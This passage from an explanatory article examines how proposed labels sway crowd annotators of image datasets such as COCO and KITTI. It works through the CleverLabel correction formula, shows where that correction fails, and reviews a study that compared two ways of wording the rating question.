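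Extra votes for the proposed class may also be correct. If the object is a cup, a proposal that persuades people to say "cup" makes the votes more accurate. The researchers use the unaided votes as the reference, but those come from the same kind of crowdworkers. Three experts also rated a sample of objects, but they were asked how likely the proposed class was, so they knew the proposal too. They rated between 3.0% and 4.4% of the new labels as clearly wrong, which was not significantly different from the rate in the original datasets. Evidently, a proposal can shift many votes without making many final labels wrong.

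When the researchers compared the old labels with their own, missing objects outnumbered wrong classes by at least 22 to one in every collection. Checking the existing labels would not have found these missing objects. COCO gained 40% more objects and KITTI 60%, partly because the original annotators had deliberately skipped some regions or labelled crowds as one object.

### Correcting the votes afterwards

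A team that knows how strongly a proposed label influences annotators can try to subtract the effect. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents CleverLabel, a method for doing this. Penquitt and colleagues adapted it for their correction.

The method starts with *A*, the share of annotators who accept the proposed class. It assumes that *A* rises in a straight line with *P*, the share who would have chosen that class without a proposal:

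*A* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*P*

Here *d* is the acceptance caused by the proposal. One way to read the formula is that a share *d* of annotators accept whatever the task proposes, while the rest judge for themselves. If *d* is 0.2, a label that nobody would choose unaided gets 20% of the votes, and one that half would choose gets 60%. In this model, *d* is the undercorrection rate for labels so wrong that nobody would choose them unaided.

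Solving for *P* gives the corrected belief:

*P* = (*A* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

Suppose 20 people see a photograph with the proposed label "wolf". Fourteen accept it, four choose "husky" and two choose "fox", so *A* is 0.7. If *d* is 0.2, the corrected share for "wolf" is (0.7 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625. The remaining 0.375 goes to the other classes in proportion to their votes, which gives 0.25 for "husky" and 0.125 for "fox".

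The original formula uses 0.99 instead of 1 in the denominator because a few people reject even a correct proposal, by mistake or preference. This changes the result for "wolf" slightly, to 0.633. The method also sets results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

CleverLabel can then blend the corrected votes with a table of how often people confuse each class with the others. By default, the votes count for three-quarters and the table for one-quarter. If the table gives "wolf" a share of 80% for photographs like this, the final share for "wolf" is 0.75 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.67, which partly reverses the correction. Blending is most useful when there are only a few votes per image.

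Many projects keep only the most popular label, and the correction rarely matters for them. With two classes, it changes the winner only if the proposed class received between 0.5 and 0.5 + *d*/2 of the votes, which is 50% to 60% when *d* is 0.2.

Estimates of *d* vary widely. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Annotating Ambiguous Images*, compared a new set of spinal X-ray-like images with four earlier collections:

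| Images | Classes | *d* | Speed-up from proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10H) | 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 times |
| Vertebrae | 4 | 0.11 | 1.2 times |
| Turkeys | 3 | 0.22 | 1.5 times |
| Mouse bones | 3 | 0.36 | 1.4 times |
| Plankton | 10 | 0.58 | 4.4 times |

The plankton figure is in the range survey offices found when clerks checked each other's codes. The figures for everyday objects and vertebrae are far lower. Proposals saved the most time with ten classes, probably because annotators without proposals had to search a longer list.

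The researchers recommend using proposals if a small bias is acceptable or if the proposals make annotation at least about three times faster. Otherwise, they advise having people label without proposals and then blending the votes with the confusion table. The results for the vertebrae images support this advice. With three, five or ten annotations per image, models trained on unaided, blended labels came slightly closer to the reference than models trained on corrected proposals, and the proposals saved too little time to make up for the difference.

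### When the correction fails

The correction works only if some people dissent, so it can't fix a mistake that everyone makes. If everyone accepts "horned viper" for a photograph of a sidewinder, *A* is 1 and the formula returns 1, whatever the value of *d*. Shared errors like this one make grouped selection risky.

The correction also needs many annotators. With one person, *A* can only be 0 or 1, and the correction changes neither value. With ten people and an acceptance rate of 70%, the correction shifts the rate by only 7.5 percentage points, while the margin of error is about 28 points before the correction and 36 after it. Schmarje and colleagues found that the correction started to help at around 20 annotations per image, far more than most projects collect.

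When the acceptance rate is lower than *d*, the formula gives a negative number, which the method replaces with zero. If three of 20 people accept "wolf" and *d* is 0.2, the correction erases their votes, even though one of them may have been right. Penquitt and colleagues therefore added a threshold below which the method leaves the votes unchanged, because they reasoned that annotators who disagree that much have not been swayed.

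A single value of *d* can't fit every class or annotator. In COCO, proposals added 16.8 points for kitchen objects and nothing for people, so one average would correct labels for people too much and labels for kitchen objects too little. Subtracting acceptance would make the bias worse where annotators lean slightly against the proposal, as in KITTI, where the best setting was *d* = 0.

Estimating *d* is hard without blind labels. One of the researchers behind CleverLabel tried to measure it by judging proposals that no unaided annotator had chosen. Under the formula, the researcher should have accepted a share *d* of them, but accepted none in any collection except plankton. The team attributed this to the researcher knowing about the bias. If that knowledge changes the bias so much, a value measured on a project's own staff may not apply to its crowdworkers.

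For this reason, Schmarje and colleagues usually set *d* to a cautious 0.1. In the four collections with real votes, proposals raised the proposed class's share by 5 to 12 percentage points. The correction removed 65% of that increase for turkeys and 46% for everyday objects, but only about a fifth for mouse bones and plankton, where the true *d* was much higher.

Even with unaided votes to tune the method, Penquitt and colleagues removed only part of the bias. They tried 371 versions for each set of objects and chose the one that worked best on half of the sample. For kitchen objects, a simpler rule worked best. It multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor and rescales the rest. This cut the average bias from 16.8 points to 7.2, but the distance between each object's corrected votes and its unaided votes fell by only 9%. The correction mostly fixed the average and did not identify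 which cups people had confirmed out of habit. These results may be slightly optimistic because they include the half of the sample used for tuning.

### The question, the annotators or the images

People may accept a doubtful label because of the task's design, because they don't know the subject, or because the image has no clear answer. An audit of a finished dataset usually can't separate these causes. ImageNet's workers might have accepted a wrong breed of terrier because the grid led them to expect it, because they couldn't tell terriers apart, or because the photograph was too blurred to identify the breed.

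Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, asked raters about the same images in two ways. They used machine-labelled photographs from Open Images that volunteers had picked out as likely to be mislabelled. In one task, raters chose between answers such as "Bird", "Not bird" and "Unable to tell". In the other, different raters saw a machine's answer and said whether it was correct. The researchers called a label clear if at least two-thirds of raters agreed on it and ambiguous otherwise.

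Of about 8,300 images that went through both tasks, 35.8% changed category. Almost all of these moved into or out of the ambiguous group, and only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no. So the wording mattered mainly for images people were already unsure about, which fits the pattern in the object collections.

The change doesn't show that people deferred to the machine. Of the ambiguous images, 1,561 became a clear yes and 325 a clear no, but "yes" means that the label fits the image, not that raters agreed with the machine. In one case, 63% of raters couldn't tell whether a picture of a flycatcher counted as a bird. When raters saw the machine's answer, which was no, 93% overruled it.

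The two tasks differed in more than their wording. They used different raters, and only the first group included Canadians. Raters in the second task could go back and change their answers, and they had to give a reason whenever they said the machine was wrong, which made disagreeing more work. Nationality alone could make a large difference. For one image, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

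A project can separate some of these causes with a fairly small sample. If it randomly assigns the same annotators to see each image with or without a proposal, any consistent difference comes from the proposal. If experts working blind agree on an image and the unaided annotators get it wrong, the annotators lack the knowledge to label it. If the experts disagree too, the image or the class definition is ambiguous.
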